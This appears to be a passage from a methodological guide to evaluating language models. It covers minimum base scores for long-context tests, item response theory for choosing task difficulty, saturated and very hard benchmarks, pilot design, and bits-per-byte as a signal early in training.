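A model may do better than blind guessing without understanding the task, so the evaluator should also consider what a partial solution would score. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) reports a "high retention ratio" of 89% for MegaBeam, a 7B model, on one of the BABILong tasks. MegaBeam scored 47% at 32k and 44% at 512k, which is a ratio of 94%, not 89%. The task gives two facts, such as that the office is north of the kitchen and the garden is south of it, and asks what is north of the kitchen. A model that found both facts but ignored the directions could guess between the office and the garden and be right about half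 the time. These scores are therefore no evidence that MegaBeam kept an ability to reason about the facts, though it may well have kept its ability to find them.

The second test, the precision rule, requires the base score to be at least ten standard errors above chance when r = 10%. Any model that passes it also passes the first test, if the chance level is the same. The first test still helps diagnose a failure. A model that fails both tests has shown no ability whose decline we could measure. If a model fails only the precision rule, it has some ability, and adding more short items will fix the problem.

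The third test concerns the cause of the failures. Suppose that length only turns right answers into wrong ones. Of the 1 − S items that the model fails on long inputs, length then accounts for B − S. If the model retains a share R of its base score, so that S = RB, length accounts for more than half of the failures when

B > 1/(2 − R)

| Share of base score retained (%) | Minimum base score (%) |
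|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 67 |
| 80 | 83 |
| 85 | 87 |

The minimum base score is higher for smaller declines because a smaller decline adds fewer failures to the ones the model already had. A model that falls from 90% to 45% fails 55 of every 100 items, and length accounts for 45 of those failures. A model that falls from 30% to 15% has the same retention, but length accounts for only 15 of its 85 failures.

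An evaluator who wants a single minimum base score could use 67%. At that level, length would explain at least half of the failures once the model had lost half its score. If guessing contributes to the scores, the evaluator should correct both the short and long scores for it before applying the test. If the long items are padded versions of the short ones, it is better to count the items that the model solved in short form but failed in long form, though lucky short answers will inflate that count.

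With a minimum base score of 67%, all the NoLiMa models pass. In the RULER results, LWM passes but LongAlpaca does not. None of the four models in the main 100-LongBench comparison passes on its overall average, since the highest base score is 59.1. If every missing point counts as a failure, length accounts for about 31% of the points Qwen 2.5 14B misses on long inputs and about 10% of those Llama 3.2 1B misses, so most of the points these models miss have other causes.

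The tests need to be applied to each task, because the overall average can also hide large differences between tasks. Llama 3.2 1B has an average base score of 28.7 over about 800 items, well above the 11% that the precision rule requires. On Passage Count, it solved about 4 of 99 items, or 4%, where the rule requires 50%. Qwen 2.5 7B fails the third test on its average score but passes it on Counting Stars, where its base score is 87.9. Huang and colleagues similarly argue for splitting scores by capability, so that evaluators can attribute failures that an average would hide.

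The formulas follow from statistics and arithmetic, given their assumptions. Several values are judgements: the 95% interval, the 10% limit on error, the definition of "most" as more than half, the 50% retention level, and the 85% in the rule for effective length. Someone who needs to detect small declines should choose stricter values.

### Objections to a minimum

A minimum base score can be criticized as arbitrary, because a model that scores 66% isn't meaningfully different from one that scores 68%. An evaluator could instead report an interval for every model and let readers decide. The intervals would make the precision test unnecessary, because readers could see that an estimate of 75% with an interval from 20% to 300% is uninformative. But an interval around uncorrected retention doesn't show whether a model was guessing or would have failed most of the items anyway, and readers tend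 to rank models by the main number. A reasonable compromise is to report the intervals, set the minimum in advance, and check whether the conclusions change if it moves by ten points in either direction.

Another objection is that a minimum excludes weak models, which are often the ones developers are working on. This is a serious drawback. Kuratov and colleagues count a task as solved at a score of 85%. On BABILong's task with two supporting facts, only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached that score without padding, so using it as the minimum would leave two models to compare. The median model scored 64%, so a minimum of 67% would also exclude at least half of the models, which suggests that the task is too hard for comparing them.

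Weak models can still provide some evidence, because no minimum is needed when a model starts below another and ends clearly above it. Llama 3.1 8B would fail the third test on Counting Stars, but it still overtakes Qwen 2.5 7B, although its lead is clear only at a length beyond both models' context windows.

The best objection to a minimum base score is that users care about absolute performance. Someone who needs answers from 64k-token contracts should choose the model with the highest score on that task at 64k, so the minimum should apply only to claims about how well a model tolerates length. A fixed threshold also suits this user, but it should depend on how serious mistakes would be in their work, and 85.6% would be a strange choice for contracts.

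### Reporting a model below the minimum

A model that falls below the minimum base score should stay in the results table with its base score, its long-context scores, their intervals and the number of items. The evaluator should leave out its retention and effective length and say why. For Llama 3.2 1B on Passage Count, the entry could read "base score 4 of 99 (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9%), too low to measure retention".

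This is clearer than the usual "under 4k", which RULER's table gives for LWM, LongChat and LongAlpaca. These models may be equally bad at the task with shorter inputs, but that entry suggests that they can cope with very short ones. NoLiMa's threshold, by contrast, is relative, so "under 1k" means that a model had already lost at least 15% of its base score by 1k.

The model should also be left unranked on tolerance for length, because placing it last would treat a missing measurement as a bad result. An average of retention over several tasks should include only the tasks that every model in the comparison passes. Otherwise, a strong model's average would include hard tasks that a weak model's average leaves out.

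The next step depends on which test the model failed. If it failed only on precision, the evaluator can run more short items. Reaching r = 10% requires about 250 independent items at a base score of 28.7%, and 2,400 at a base score of 4%. If the model failed the third test, more items won't help, and the evaluator needs an easier task or a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

A model close to the minimum may pass by luck, in which case its base score is too high. The evaluator should therefore calculate its retention using its score on a fresh set of short items, as when selecting items by their short results.

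### Reporting where the score crosses the threshold

Even for models that meet the minimum base score, an effective length looks more exact than it is, because evaluators test only a few lengths. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, recommends reporting the last length at which a model passed and the first at which it failed. In one example, the model follows a variable through six steps, with 30 trials at each length. Qwen3-8B got 30 of 30 right at 2k tokens, 9 of 30 at 16k and 10 of 30 at 28k.

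With a threshold of 85%, the usual definition gives an effective length of 2k, but the score could have crossed the threshold anywhere between 2k and 16k. Reporting that range would be more accurate, and a test at 4k or 8k would narrow it. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B got every trial right up to 28k, so Verma reports their effective length as at least 28k.

The rise from 9 correct answers at 16k to 10 at 28k is a difference of one trial and could easily be luck. The 95% intervals are 17 to 48% at 16k and 19 to 51% at 28k. With a threshold of one third, however, the model would fail at 16k and pass at 28k. A rule that takes the longest length with a passing score would then give 28k, despite the failure at 16k. A better rule also requires a pass at every shorter length.

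The bracket should also allow for noise. Its lower end can be the last length at which the whole 95% interval is above the threshold, and its upper end can be the first length at which the whole interval is below it. With 30 trials and a threshold of 85%, only a perfect score puts the whole interval above the threshold, since the interval for 29 correct answers extends down to 83%.

Even the much larger RULER samples leave some results uncertain. Phi-3 medium fails the relative rule at 64k with a retention of 84.2%, but the 95% interval is about 83.0% to 85.4% if we treat the 6,500 items at each length as independent. Its retention therefore crosses the threshold somewhere between 32k and 128k. LWM's result at 32k is equally uncertain, so its crossing is somewhere between 16k and 64k.

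If a model passes at every tested length, the longest of those lengths is only a lower limit on its effective length. Nine models in RULER's online table have an effective length of "over 128k", with scores at 128k ranging from 84.4 to 95.1. Huang and colleagues point out that a score at 128k can't distinguish a model that remains stable up to a million tokens from one that collapses just after 128k. A length that the evaluator couldn't run is also untested and shouldn't count as a failure. Verma's first attempt to run Qwen3-32B with a 32k limit failed because the server couldn't reserve enough memory, which is unrelated to how well the model would have answered.

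## Choosing task difficulty so that models can be told apart

A test can't separate models if they all score 3% or all score 99%. The best difficulty is in between and depends on the models and what the evaluator wants to compare. The choice is awkward for long-context tests, because the task has to be easy on a short input and hard on a long one.

### How informative an item is

Exam designers use item response theory to work out how difficult their questions should be. The theory gives each test-taker (here, each model) an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. The log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), where a, the question's discrimination, sets how quickly the success rate rises with ability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

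An item's information is the amount it adds to the precision of a model's estimated ability. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly. A small increase in ability raises p at a rate of ap(1 − p), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is p(1 − p). Information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

information = (ap(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = a²p(1 − p)

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model's success rate p is 50%. Scores near 50% have the largest standard error, but they change so much with ability that they still give the most precise estimate of it. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, 100 items at a success rate of 50% give a standard error of 0.2 log-odds units. At a success rate of 95%, the same precision requires 526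 items.

Guessing makes low scores less informative, because some of the correct answers have nothing to do with ability. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, give a formula that allows for this. If a guess is right with probability c, and a strong enough model always succeeds, it simplifies to

information = a²(p − c)²(1 − p) / ((1 − c)²p)

The peak is then at p = (1 + √(1 + 8c))/4, which is 68% for four options and 81% for two. The table shows information as a percentage of the highest value possible without guessing.

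| Success rate (%) | No guessing | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84 | 4 |
| 50 | 100 | 44 |
| 68 | 87 | 62 |
| 90 | 36 | 33 |
| 98 | 8 | 8 |

Guessing makes hard multiple-choice items much less useful for telling models apart, though it has little effect on easy ones. A four-option test on which models score around 30% needs about 24 times as many items to tell them apart as well as an open-answer test on which they score 50%. If a multiple-choice test can't be set at the ideal difficulty, it should therefore be too easy rather than too hard.

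In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one of eight safety benchmarks, and only by the more lenient of two criteria. But they scored written responses, mostly on whether the model refused a request, so there was little to guess. Their result therefore doesn't justify ignoring guessing on multiple-choice tests.

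### Matching items to each model

If the best items for a model are those it gets right about half the time, weak and strong models should get different items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried this on six benchmarks. They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item. Each new model starts with the same item. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability.

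They tested the method on six models whose developers had published snapshots from training, using 61 to 94 snapshots of each. The table shows their results with 50 items per benchmark. The rank error is the average distance between a snapshot's predicted rank and its actual rank on a different benchmark of the same capability. The fluctuation is the sum of the changes in score from one snapshot to the next, divided by the overall change.

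| | Random items, accuracy | Random items, estimated ability | Matched items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluctuation | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |

Scoring by estimated ability, which weights items differently, produced most of the improvement in rank error, while matching the items to the model produced most of the reduction in noise. With 500 items, matching still halved the fluctuation (from 10.2 to 4.9), but the rank error fell only from 9.1 to 8.3. The method also avoided faulty items, because items with wrong answer keys tend to discriminate poorly. A random sample of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in a matched sample.

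These are large gains, but they would be hard to reproduce for long inputs. An item's difficulty changes with the length of its context, so the evaluator would need results from many models at every length. Items that none of the original models solved also can't be ranked by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that a new model stronger than the original ones would quickly reach these items, and recommend updating the estimates regularly.

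### Letting length supply the difficulty

Matching items to ability seems to conflict with the need for a high base score. Short items are most informative about a model when it gets half of them right, but such a model falls below the suggested minimum base score of 67%, and most of its failures on long inputs would not be caused by length.

Treating the short and long versions as separate tests resolves the conflict. The long version has to separate the models, so its scores should be in the middle of the range. The short version only has to show that the models can do the task, so its scores should be high. The added length should account for the drop in scores between the two versions.

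Suppose two models have the same base score, and a long input lowers one model's ability by 2.5 log-odds units and the other's by 3.5. The table shows how well 100 long items would separate them.

| Base score (%) | Long scores (%) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | 98.8 and 96.8 | 1.0 |
| 95 | 60.9 and 36.5 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 24.7 and 10.8 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 7.6 and 2.9 | 1.5 |

A base score of 95% works best here because it is about 3 log-odds units above 50%, and length lowers scores by an average of 3 units. If length lowered them by only 1 unit, a base score of 73% would put the long-input scores closest to 50%. But then most of the failures on long inputs would also occur on short inputs. It would be better to keep the base score at 95% and use longer inputs or padding that is harder to ignore.

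A short item with a 95% success rate gives little information about a model's ability, but it uses far fewer tokens than a long one. About 526 such items measure ability as precisely as 100 long items with a 50% success rate. At 2k tokens each, the short items use about 8% as many tokens in total as the long items do at 128k each.

Modarressi and colleagues designed NoLiMa this way. In one item, a hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, a model only has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Before using the questions, they tested Llama 3.3 70B with each hidden sentence placed in 100 short passages of about 250 tokens, and it answered correctly 99.8% of the time.

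The next table shows how the scores of NoLiMa's 13 models spread out as the text gets longer. The last column divides the standard deviation of those scores by the standard error of an average model's score on 100 independent items. A higher value of this signal-to-noise ratio means that the test separates the models better.

| NoLiMa | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation between models (points) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
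|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90.2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 4k | 69.5 | 15.0 | 3.2 |
| 8k | 56.6 | 16.3 | 3.3 |
| 32k | 33.8 | 17.3 | 3.7 |

Some of the spread between models at 32k tokens comes from differences that already existed on short inputs, but those differences are small by comparison. If the questions had been hard enough to spread the models out at 250 tokens, we couldn't tell how much of the spread at 32k came from length.

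Small changes to the question also affect its difficulty in long contexts. When the question mentioned the opera house by name, Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.5 at 32k, so the task was too easy to separate strong models. The model scored 56.2 when it had to connect the opera house to Dresden, and 25.9 when it had to take the further step of connecting Dresden to the state of Saxony. Listing four characters as possible answers raised the last two scores to 93.1 and 87.2. The model can search the text for the listed names, so a multiple-choice format can remove most of the difficulty that length adds.

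### Tasks that are too easy or too hard from the start

Hsieh and colleagues also kept RULER's tasks easy at short lengths, for example by asking for only three words in the frequent-words task. They say harder versions led to much worse scores on short inputs, but they don't include those results in the paper.

Keeping the tasks easy made drops in score easier to interpret but left little room to compare the best models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.7 at 4k and 94.4 at 128k, a drop too small to measure how its performance declines. Hsieh and colleagues suggest testing it on a harder version of RULER. Asking for more words would be the wrong way to make RULER harder, because it would also lower the scores at 4k.

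Other benchmarks have made their tasks too difficult. On BABILong's counting task, for example, accuracy is 28% before any padding. The Ancestral Tree Challenge requires the model to follow a long chain of facts about family relationships, and Modarressi and colleagues also criticise it as too complex, even for inputs under 1k tokens.

The counting task could work well for comparing how models count on short inputs, because an item with a 28% success rate provides 81% of the maximum information if guessing plays no part. But it is a poor test of how well models tolerate length. Detecting the difference between 80% and 60% retention would take about 780 long items per model at a base score of 28%, compared with 109 at 90%, even if the evaluator already knew that the base scores were equal.

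### What makes a long task harder

A designer who wants more difficulty at long lengths needs to know which changes leave the short version easy. The best evidence comes from LURCH, the set of 6,550 questions that Qin and colleagues collected from 17 existing tasks. They measured three properties of each question besides the length of its text:

- **Evidence scope** is the share of the text that the model needs in order to answer. The median is only 0.66%.
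- **Evidence dispersion** is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 if all the evidence is in one block and 1 if the evidence stretches from the start of the text to the end.
- **Reasoning depth** is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step needs the result of the one before. Looking up two release dates and comparing them has a depth of two, because the lookups don't depend on each other.

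They tested four models and estimated how scores vary with each property, with length and the other properties held fixed. The middle column below compares a question at the 75th percentile of its task with one at the 25th. The last column compares how much scores change at those same two percentiles when length rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile within the task.

| Property | Change in score (points) | Effect of length when the property is low and high (points) |
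|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.1 | −0.8 and −1.6 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 | −1.1 and −2.0 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 | −1.2 and −1.8 |
| Length | −1.7 | |

These effects are small. Qin and colleagues write that performance "degrades sharply" with length when the evidence is widely dispersed, but the difference in the table is less than one point. Adding the three properties to a statistical model that already included task, language model and length reduced its prediction error by only 0.6%. The effects can add up, though. The 164 questions above their task's median on all three properties, but not extreme on any, scored 5.4 points below average.

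The results are also correlational. Questions with dispersed evidence may be harder for other reasons, and nobody tested this by moving the evidence within a text. Reasoning depth is difficult to measure. Two language models estimated it for every question and agreed exactly on only 66% of them.

Even so, the last column helps in choosing what to vary, and dispersion looks like the safest option. If a designer places two facts 10% and 90% of the way through a text, they are about 1,600 tokens apart at 2k and 102,000 apart at 128k. The short version should stay easy because both facts are still within a couple of pages of each other.

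A designer can also make a task harder by increasing its scope, the amount of information a question needs. A question that needs ten facts instead of two gives the model more chances to miss one in a long text, but it also requires more work in a short one, so the designer can add facts only until the base score begins to fall. In a padded test, the number of facts should stay the same at every length, or the task will change along with the length.

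Reasoning depth is the riskiest of the three. A six-step chain is just as long in a 2k text as in a 128k one, so it lowers the base score directly. The evidence that depth makes length more harmful is weak, since the difference of 0.7 points has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 0.1. NoLiMa's questions about Saxony show that one extra step can work if the short version remains easy. On the ten hardest NoLiMa questions, Llama 3.3 70B had a base score of 98.3.

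Adding distractors is another option, because a short text has room for only a few of them. In RULER, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the irrelevant essays with sentences in the same form as the one the model had to find. When these filled the whole text, Yi-34B's score at 256k fell by about 40 points. But even one distractor can lower the base score. When Modarressi and colleagues added a single irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword, GPT-4o's base score fell from 99.3 to 93.8, which would still be acceptable, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 97.3 to 84.4. Distractors also change what the test measures, because a model that does badly may be easily misled rather than unable to handle length.

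### Gaps in difficulty

A benchmark can have a suitable average difficulty but few items near a particular model's ability. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines how items are spread over the range of difficulty. It places each item between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest), so a benchmark score is an average over the difficulties where the benchmark has items.

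A benchmark can also mislead when its mix of difficulties doesn't match the one the evaluator wants. If two models are equally good at easy questions but differ on hard ones, a benchmark of mostly easy questions will show them as nearly tied, even if the evaluator cares more about the hard ones. Sun and colleagues measure this mismatch by W, the average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the desired mix. They prove that if the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the desired mix by at most L × W, so the benchmark ranks the models correctly whenever the gap on the desired mix is larger than L × W. For MATH-500, a set of maths problems, W is 0.164 when the desired mix is an even spread. With L = 0.5, the measured gap could be off by up to about 8 points.

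The other problem is a gap in coverage. Suppose a model improves only on questions within a certain range of difficulty. If the benchmark has no items in that range, its score won't change, however many times the evaluator runs it. Sun and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the widest gap between neighbouring items, G. They consider improvements of at least some fixed size across a range of width w:

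- If w is no larger than G, the whole improvement could fall inside the gap. In the worst case, no statistical test can do better than its false positive rate.
- If w is larger than G, the range must include at least one item. With enough repeated runs of that item, a test will almost certainly detect the improvement.

They estimated these quantities for 25 benchmarks, using 12 models for most of them. Ten benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 from an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. Small benchmarks had the widest gaps, such as 0.217 for AMC23, which has 40 maths competition problems, and 0.179 for AIME24, which has 30. Larger benchmarks can also have wide gaps, such as 0.165 for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems.

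The theorem is correct, but its worst case may be rare: a model improves on questions of medium difficulty without improving at all on slightly easier or harder ones. This cannot happen in the item response model that Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty, because any increase in ability raises the chance of success on every item. Under their assumptions, a gap in difficulty between items reduces precision but does not completely hide an improvement. An item one log-odds unit away from a model's ability provides 79% of the maximum information, and an item three units away provides 18%. Gaps matter when they are wide and close to the ability of the models being compared.

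Every current model could solve all of a benchmark that has an even spread and no large gaps, because each benchmark's own items define the 0 and 1 of its scale. These measures therefore can't replace a check of the actual scores.

Sun and colleagues developed BenchFill to fill the gaps. It uses a language model to rewrite existing items to reach a target difficulty in the middle of a gap. It estimates each new item's difficulty by running it on the models with known abilities, then starts the next round from the closest attempts. After up to eight rounds, it keeps the item nearest the target, which people then check. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, close to the 35% that perfectly placed items would achieve. A simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%.

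This shows that BenchFill can produce items of a chosen estimated difficulty, but Sun and colleagues don't show that the expanded benchmarks rank models better or detect progress sooner. The final difficulties may also be less accurate than they appear, because picking the closest of up to 128 attempts favours items whose estimates landed near the target by luck. Running the chosen items again would give a fairer estimate.

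In a long-context test, adding intermediate lengths is an easier way to fill a gap than writing new questions.

### Saturated benchmarks

The same reasoning applies to tests of general capability. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when most models score close to the maximum. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted ability and difficulty to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as a single item. They cite WinoGrande, a test of common sense, as an example of a benchmark too easy to distinguish OpenAI's o1 from o3. On their fitted curve, the two models would score 90.7% and 92.5%. Separating them reliably would take about 3,900 items per model, compared with about 1,200 on a similar benchmark whose difficulty was midway between their abilities.

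A saturated benchmark may still contain useful items. One model's accuracy on HellaSwag, another test of common sense, showed no clear improvement over the last 30% of its training. When Hofmann and colleagues matched the items to the model, its estimated ability kept rising until training ended.

Zhou and colleagues selected the 1,000 most informative of 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The resulting ranking of strong models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a ranking based on human preferences, compared with 0.24 when all the items were used. These values fit a comparison of seven models in which the two rankings agreed on 20 of 21 pairs with the selected items and on 13 with all the items. The improvement is large, but seven models is a small sample, and the researchers had used the same models' answers to estimate which items were informative.

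Selecting items by discrimination alone didn't work. The chosen items separated the weak models from the strong ones very well, but all the strong models got the same score on them.

Saturated short benchmarks can also make good long-context tests when padded, because nearly all models can do the short version. Du and colleagues did this with MMLU and HumanEval. The main danger is that a model may have memorised the answers to a well-known benchmark and would then seem more tolerant of length than it is.

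### Very hard benchmarks

A benchmark can also be too hard to tell models apart. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems on which the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

Scores close to zero also hide progress. A gain in ability that raises a model's score from 2% to 10% on a hard test would raise it from 50% to 84% on an easier test with the same discrimination. From 0.2%, the same gain would raise the score to only 1.1%, a change that a 100-item test would probably not detect. Comparing models at such low scores is difficult too, since reliably separating true scores of 2% and 4% takes more than 1,100 items per model.

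It is also hard to tell how difficult such a test is. Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores are on the flat part of the curve near zero. And if every model fails an item, the results don't show whether it is extremely hard or has a wrong answer key. Zhou and colleagues estimate that even very strong models would have low success rates on some items in GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, two science benchmarks, and they blame flawed questions. But these benchmarks were also among the three hardest in their study, and with only 12 models it would be easy to mistake a very hard question for a flawed one.

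There are still good reasons to launch very hard tests. Most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as Ho and colleagues point out, so a test that suits today's models may be useless by the time other researchers adopt it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that hard items are a public good. Writing them takes scarce experts, and private developers will invest too little in them because the benefits go mostly to other people. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the paper's model assumes that costs rise increasingly fast with difficulty, and its evidence on the price of expert work comes from micro1, a company that sells it.

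Their own model also supports a more moderate conclusion. It implies that an item is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and that an item far above that level is as uninformative as one far below. This favours items that the best models sometimes solve, with some harder ones kept for later models. A test made up only of problems that no model can solve can show when a future capability appears, but it is not suitable for ranking models until scores rise. Including easier items from the start would let the same test rank current models and detect the new capability.

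A long-context test can be very hard and still be informative. If a model scores 95% on a task at 2k tokens and 3% at a million, the low score reflects the longer input, because the model can clearly do the task. Testing lengths in between would show where the score drops and separate models that all score close to zero at the longest length.

### Running a pilot

Predicting difficulty from the design of a task is unreliable, so it is worth testing several versions on a small scale before building the full benchmark:

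1. **Write three to five versions of the task.** Change only one thing between them, such as the number of facts the model has to combine.
2. **Choose weak and strong models.** Around six to twelve should be enough, including some that are close in ability. Sun and colleagues ranked models by a public leaderboard, took one from each part of the ranking, and added a few from the top and bottom.
3. **Run about 100 short items per version.** Discard any version on which the models of interest fall below the minimum base score. It is better still if they score around 90 to 95%.
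4. **Run the remaining versions on long inputs.** Use the same questions and evidence. One or two lengths are enough at this stage, and 32k costs a quarter as much as 128k.
5. **Calculate the signal-to-noise ratio at each length.** Even identical models would have a ratio of about 1, because chance alone makes their scores differ. Keep the versions with much higher ratios on long inputs.

Looking at both lengths is important when choosing task difficulty. The invented results below are for one weak and one strong model, with 100 items per score.

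| Facts to combine | Short scores, weak and strong (%) | Long scores, weak and strong (%) | Long gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 and 100 | 93 and 98 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 95 and 99 | 55 and 85 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 82 and 97 | 30 and 70 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 35 and 80 | 8 and 35 | 4.9 |

The one-fact version is so easy that it doesn't separate the models. The eight-fact version separates them as well on long inputs as the two-fact version does, but the models are already 45 points apart on short inputs, so it mainly measures base ability. The two-fact and four-fact versions are both worth keeping. If the evaluator can run only one, the two-fact version gives the cleaner comparison because the models score almost the same on short inputs.

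The evaluator should repeat the signal-to-noise calculation using only the strongest models, because the experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that items that separate weak models from strong ones may be useless for telling the strong ones apart. If no version of the task separates the strongest models, the task may need longer inputs or evidence spread more widely through them.

The final benchmark should use new items written to the chosen design, because picking the items that best separated the pilot models tends to select items that did so by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their models into two halves and choosing the 25 items that discriminated best on one half. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on the other half. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised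 this share to 68%. The study used up to 192 models, and a pilot with ten would be far less reliable for single items.

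## Comparing models that cannot yet do the task

Developers can't always pick a task that suits the model's ability. Someone choosing training data for a large model usually tries the options on small models first, and a partly trained model may fail nearly everything it will later do well. By the time the scores are high enough to compare, it is too late to change how the model is trained. Developers therefore need another measurement that shows which model is ahead while accuracy is still near zero.

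### Do small models predict the ranking of large ones?

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied which benchmarks are useful for such early decisions. They used models trained on 25 collections of text, in seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion (1B) parameters. If a small model trained on collection A beats one trained on collection B, a developer would choose A for the large model. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections that the small models rank in the same order as the 1B models. The 25 collections make 300 pairs, for which guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

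To explain why some benchmarks have higher decision accuracy than others, they defined three quantities:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / mean score of all the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints / mean of those scores

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The signal comes from the final checkpoints of models trained with similar amounts of computation, and the noise is averaged over those models.

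This noise is the variation in a model's score as training continues. It differs from the sampling error of earlier sections because every checkpoint answers the same items. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1B model, for example, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 points. Retraining a model with a different random start or data order also changes its score, but measuring this takes a lot of compute. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more in these two ways (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

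The signal in this ratio is the gap between the best and worst models, so even 25 identical models would have a ratio of about 4 by chance.

Signal and noise each had little relation to decision accuracy on their own, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79 (R² = 0.63). An appendix table gives a lower R² of 0.57. The researchers chose this measure of signal from more than 20 because it correlated best. Choosing a measure this way usually makes a result look stronger than it is, but that hardly matters here because the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean does equally well.

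A benchmark's ratio also depends on model size. On Minerva MATH 500, a set of maths problems, it rises from 0.9 for 1.5B models to 4.5 for 7B models. On SocialIQA, which asks about social situations, it falls from 8.7 for 1.5B models to 2.0 for 32B models.

The way the small models were trained can also cause poor predictions. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared the rankings of data recipes obtained with small and large models. With standard learning rates, which set how much a model changes at each training step, the rank correlation was below 0.75. With smaller learning rates for the small models, it was above 0.92.

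### Bits-per-byte

The most effective remedy that Heineman and colleagues tested was to stop asking whether the model's answer is right and measure how likely the model was to give the right answer:

bits-per-byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

A byte is about one English letter, and a lower loss is better. If a model gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 1/32, its loss is 5 bits, or 1 bit per byte. If more training raises the probability to 1/8, the loss falls to 0.6 bits per byte, even if the model still gives a wrong answer a higher probability. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

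The advantage of per-token loss over accuracy is greatest for long answers. Suppose the correct answer has 20 tokens and a model gives each one a 50% probability. If the model samples its answers, it will get the whole answer right about once in a million attempts. A model that gives each token 70% will succeed about once in 1,250 attempts. Both would very likely score zero on a 100-item test, but the loss per token is 1 bit for the first model and about 0.5 for the second.

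The table shows how six benchmarks changed when Heineman and colleagues replaced the usual score, such as accuracy, with bits-per-byte. The ratio is for 1B models, and decision accuracy is for 150M models predicting the ranking of 1B models. The last column gives the relative error when they forecast a 13B model's result from models of 1B or smaller.

| Usual score to bits-per-byte | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy (%) | Forecast error (%) |
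|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (maths problems) | 1.9 to 88.6 | 51 to 90 | 11.9 to 1.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 to 7.0 | 46 to 77 | 38.6 to 5.9 |
| MBPP (simple programming) | 2.0 to 41.8 | 68 to 95 | 23.6 to 1.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 1.5 to 64.8 | 48 to 62 | 5.1 to 6.6 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 23.8 to 29.0 | 60 to 62 | 7.6 to 27.8 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 to 22.6 | 82 to 83 | 3.5 to 18.6 |

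With the usual score, a 150M model's results on Minerva MATH or GSM8K were no better than chance for choosing training data. With bits-per-byte, they put training datasets in the same order as the 1B models' results for 90% of pairs on Minerva MATH and 77% on GSM8K. Across all the benchmarks, switching to bits-per-byte improved decision accuracy in 90% of cases and reduced forecast error in 73%.

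These figures are less impressive than they look, because Heineman and colleagues measured both the small and large models in bits-per-byte. The 90% means that bits-per-byte at 150M predicted bits-per-byte at 1B, not which 1B model would solve more maths problems. They couldn't easily have tested that on Minerva MATH, where the 1B models' accuracy was mostly noise. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses a harder test, comparing small models' scores with the actual accuracy of 1B models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It also warns that loss on generic text is a poor guide to accuracy, which is a reason to measure loss on the task's own answers.

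### Where bits-per-byte did not help

SQuAD and Jeopardy gained almost nothing in decision accuracy, and their forecast errors grew several times larger. The 13B model can already do both tasks, scoring about 87% and 83%, so the usual score was working well. The relative error also exaggerates the problem because the losses are small. The errors in the appendix imply a loss of about 0.15 bits per byte for the 13B model on SQuAD, so an error of 0.05 is about a third of the loss. Retention has the same problem when it divides by a small number.

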